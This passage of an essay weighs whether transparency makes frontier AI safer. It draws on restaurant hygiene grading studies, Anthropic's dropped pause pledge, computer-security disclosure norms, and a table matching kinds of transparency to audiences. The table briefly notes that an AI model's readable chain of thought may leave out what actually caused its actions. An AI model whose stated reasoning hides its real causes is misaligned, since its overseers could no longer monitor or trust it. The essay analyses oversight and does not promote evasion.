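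They can also judge some conduct without measuring a model's capabilities. For example, they can check the record to see whether the company tested a model for as long as it promised, without having to answer the difficult scientific question of whether the model could help to design a novel weapon.

### Restaurant grades as evidence that people act

Disclosure laws in other fields are much older than those for frontier AI, and their best-known success is the restaurant grading system in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county responded within a month with an ordinance requiring restaurants to display a grade card from their hygiene inspections. It took effect on 16 January 1998, although cities within the county could choose whether to adopt it.

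In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie treated the sudden change as a natural experiment. They had the result of every inspection in the county, sales-tax data for individual restaurants, and hospital admissions for all of California. The grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Since inspectors might have become more lenient, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%.

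To separate the effect of the cards from everything else that was going on, they compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and foodborne illness with other digestive disorders. The idea behind this can be written as a triple difference:

effect = (ΔF_LA − ΔF_C) − (ΔD_LA − ΔD_C)

F is the average logarithm of foodborne admissions, D is the same average for other digestive disorders, Δ is the change after January 1998, and C is the comparison area. Subtracting the comparison area removes changes that also happened elsewhere, and subtracting the other disorders removes changes that affected digestive admissions in Los Angeles generally.

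Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since the study. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) found that officials or commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the adoption debates they identified. But the finding didn't hold up when Ho and colleagues re-examined it.

The original analysis used hospital data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added reports of laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The new data showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles introduced its cards. The main source was apparently a single large egg ranch, and cases were already falling by 1998. That year the reported salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by 41% in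 Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the rest of Southern California, as though its counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. The model estimated about the same "effect" there, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

They also used those counties as the comparison area. Foodborne admissions fell by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, or about 17%, both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The triple difference is therefore close to zero. The original model omitted a term that lets the two kinds of illness follow different trends in the comparison area, and without it the same data produce an apparent fall of 0.28.

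Adding the missing term still left a fall of about 0.20 where cards were mandatory, with the rest of California as the comparison area. That fall shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.10 when Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, the other leading foodborne infection.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions had still fallen markedly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have had effects there too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two earlier years of data, which include the peak of the outbreak, leaves no evidence of an effect.

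Ho and colleagues seem to have the better case, because illness fell about as much in counties without the cards as in the county that had them. But this doesn't prove that grading had no effect on health. In an earlier abstract, they acknowledge that their improved methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. They also didn't re-examine the findings about inspection scores and revenue.

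A later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, supports the finding that customers respond. In a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others, and a prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%. Receiving an alert also made a restaurant less likely to receive another.

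Results from other fields are mixed. In the studies that Ho and colleagues cite, report cards led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was minimal. Report cards on heart surgery made things worse overall because they changed which patients hospitals selected.

The evidence for premise 4 is therefore fairly good on behaviour, but poor on whether that behaviour reduces harm. An AI developer could likewise improve its score on whatever it must disclose without making its models much safer. Diners can also protect themselves from a dirty kitchen by eating elsewhere, but customers who leave a careless AI developer are still exposed if somebody uses its model to start an epidemic. For severe risks, someone with power over the developer has to act.

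### The pledge that Anthropic dropped in public

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. As PC Gamer quotes it, the policy implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't put the safeguards in place fast enough. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge.

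Anthropic gave several reasons: ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others that the risk was serious, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judges that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. The argument may be right, but every developer can make it, and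 if they all do, none will pause.

Anthropic disclosed the revision unusually well. It published the old and new policies, explained the change, and admitted that parts of its original plan hadn't worked. Readers could easily tell that the new policy was less binding. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company as "basically giving up on hard commitments". But the policy took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so outsiders could only complain.

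Ananny and Crawford's point about timing suggests an improvement. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, the public takes part while a proposal is still being developed. A developer could similarly publish a proposed change to its safety policy a month before adopting it. The developer might ignore objections, but employees, customers and legislators would at least have time to raise them.

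Anthropic says earlier versions of the policy pushed its own staff to develop better filters against weapons misuse. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that the same principles informed laws in California, New York and the EU. The rival frameworks and the laws exist, but the account of the policy's influence is Anthropic's own. Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would require stronger safeguards when models reached its thresholds, but it says this mostly didn't happen.

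The new version depends on premise 4 more than the old one did. Anthropic now publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", grades its own progress towards them, and promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months. A pledge to pause, if kept, would have limited Anthropic even if nobody outside was paying attention, whereas a nonbinding goal limits the company only if its own staff take it seriously or missing it has consequences for the company.

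Anthropic has also promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. Such a promise is useful only if developers can verify one another's conduct, which would require rivals to disclose more to each other than they do now.

### The case for secrecy, and against relying on it

AI developers withhold some safety information because they fear that people would use it to do harm. Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish the details of his submarine designs for much the same reason, fearing that people would use them to commit murder at sea. Developers also argue that a company will invest less in new methods if competitors can copy them, and Bostrom worries that disclosure could help less careful rivals. Training data may also contain private information about people who never agreed to its publication.

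Computer-security specialists have heard similar arguments for decades and mostly distrust them. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later restated this as the maxim that the enemy knows the system. Specialists now use "security by obscurity" to criticize protecting a system mainly by hiding how it works.

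Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-designed system makes it somewhat harder to attack. Secrecy becomes a problem when the designers rely on it, because an attacker may find an unpublished flaw while the people who could have fixed it remain unaware. Publication lets many more people look for flaws and helps other designers learn what to avoid.

The history of anonymised data is a good example. Organisations including Netflix and AOL published user records with the names removed. Specialists had warned that this might not protect anyone, but few organisations took the risk seriously until researchers identified people in the data. Organisations are now much more careful, but nobody can retract the records already published.

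Security researchers have also found a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher first reports a flaw privately to the people who can fix it, then publishes it after they have had time to do so. Companies often pay for such reports. This practice answers Ananny and Crawford's worry about false choices, because it specifies who should learn what, and when. Hall and colleagues likewise don't claim that a company must publish every detail of a system.

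Supporters of transparency argue that openness hasn't crippled the security industry, despite long-standing warnings about trade secrets. This is reassuring for AI but hardly decisive, because the training methods behind a frontier model may be worth far more to a rival than the design of a typical security product.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The case for publishing a software flaw depends largely on somebody being able to fix it. Flaws in AI models can be much harder to fix, so some researchers think biosecurity is a better comparison than computer security. If a developer can't block a method of getting past a model's safeguards, delaying publication by 90 days only postpones the harm.

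Some information, such as a recipe for a biological weapon, is dangerous even when it reveals no flaw, and examining it doesn't make it any safer. Kerckhoffs was concerned with systems that keep an enemy out, which can become stronger when people examine them. The security argument therefore supports publishing how a developer protects its model much more than it supports publishing the dangerous answers the model gave in testing.

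Hall and colleagues identify other differences. Engineers can usually describe a security system without revealing the private data that passes through it, but a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and even limited access to the model may expose some of that data. It is also less clear whom to warn about a flaw. If a model repeats someone's medical record, a researcher might reasonably tell the developer, the hospital that owned the record or the patient, whose interests may conflict with one another.

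Publishing the measures used to train and judge a model can also make them less useful. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this in security. A sensible compromise would be to publish what a test measures and its pass mark, but keep some of the questions private.

Premise 5 therefore has to be judged separately for each piece of information. Disclosure probably does more good than harm for incident reports, the length of safety tests and records of who approved a release, provided anything that would help an attacker is removed. The opposite is probably true of detailed weapons instructions. Descriptions of safeguards fall in between, because outside scrutiny may improve the safeguards, but attackers may learn from the descriptions first.

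### For whom the argument works

How well the argument holds up depends on what a developer makes visible and who is looking.

| Sense of transparency | Who can make most use of it | Premise most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the model's computation | The developer's own researchers, who can also retrain the model | 2: current methods explain only parts of a model |
| Readable chains of thought | The developer's monitoring staff | 1: the text may leave out what caused an action |
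| Published documents | Researchers, journalists and legislators | 3: test results may not show whether a model is safe |
| Open weights | Outside researchers | 5: for a model with dangerous abilities, the harm may exceed the gain |
| Openness about decisions and incidents | Regulators, courts and auditors | 4: outsiders often learn of a decision too late to change it |

The developer's staff are best placed to act on what they learn, but they work for the company whose conduct is in question. An auditor with confidential access can get better information than the public, and this access exposes much less to attackers and rivals than publication would. Auditors usually can't stop a release, however, so their findings have to reach a board, regulator or court that can.

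The argument that transparency improves safety by informing the general public works well for ordinary products, where a clear warning may be enough to make customers go elsewhere, but badly for severe risks, which most people can neither assess nor avoid by changing chatbots. Public disclosure can still help people indirectly if it gives a journalist or legislator enough evidence to demand an answer.
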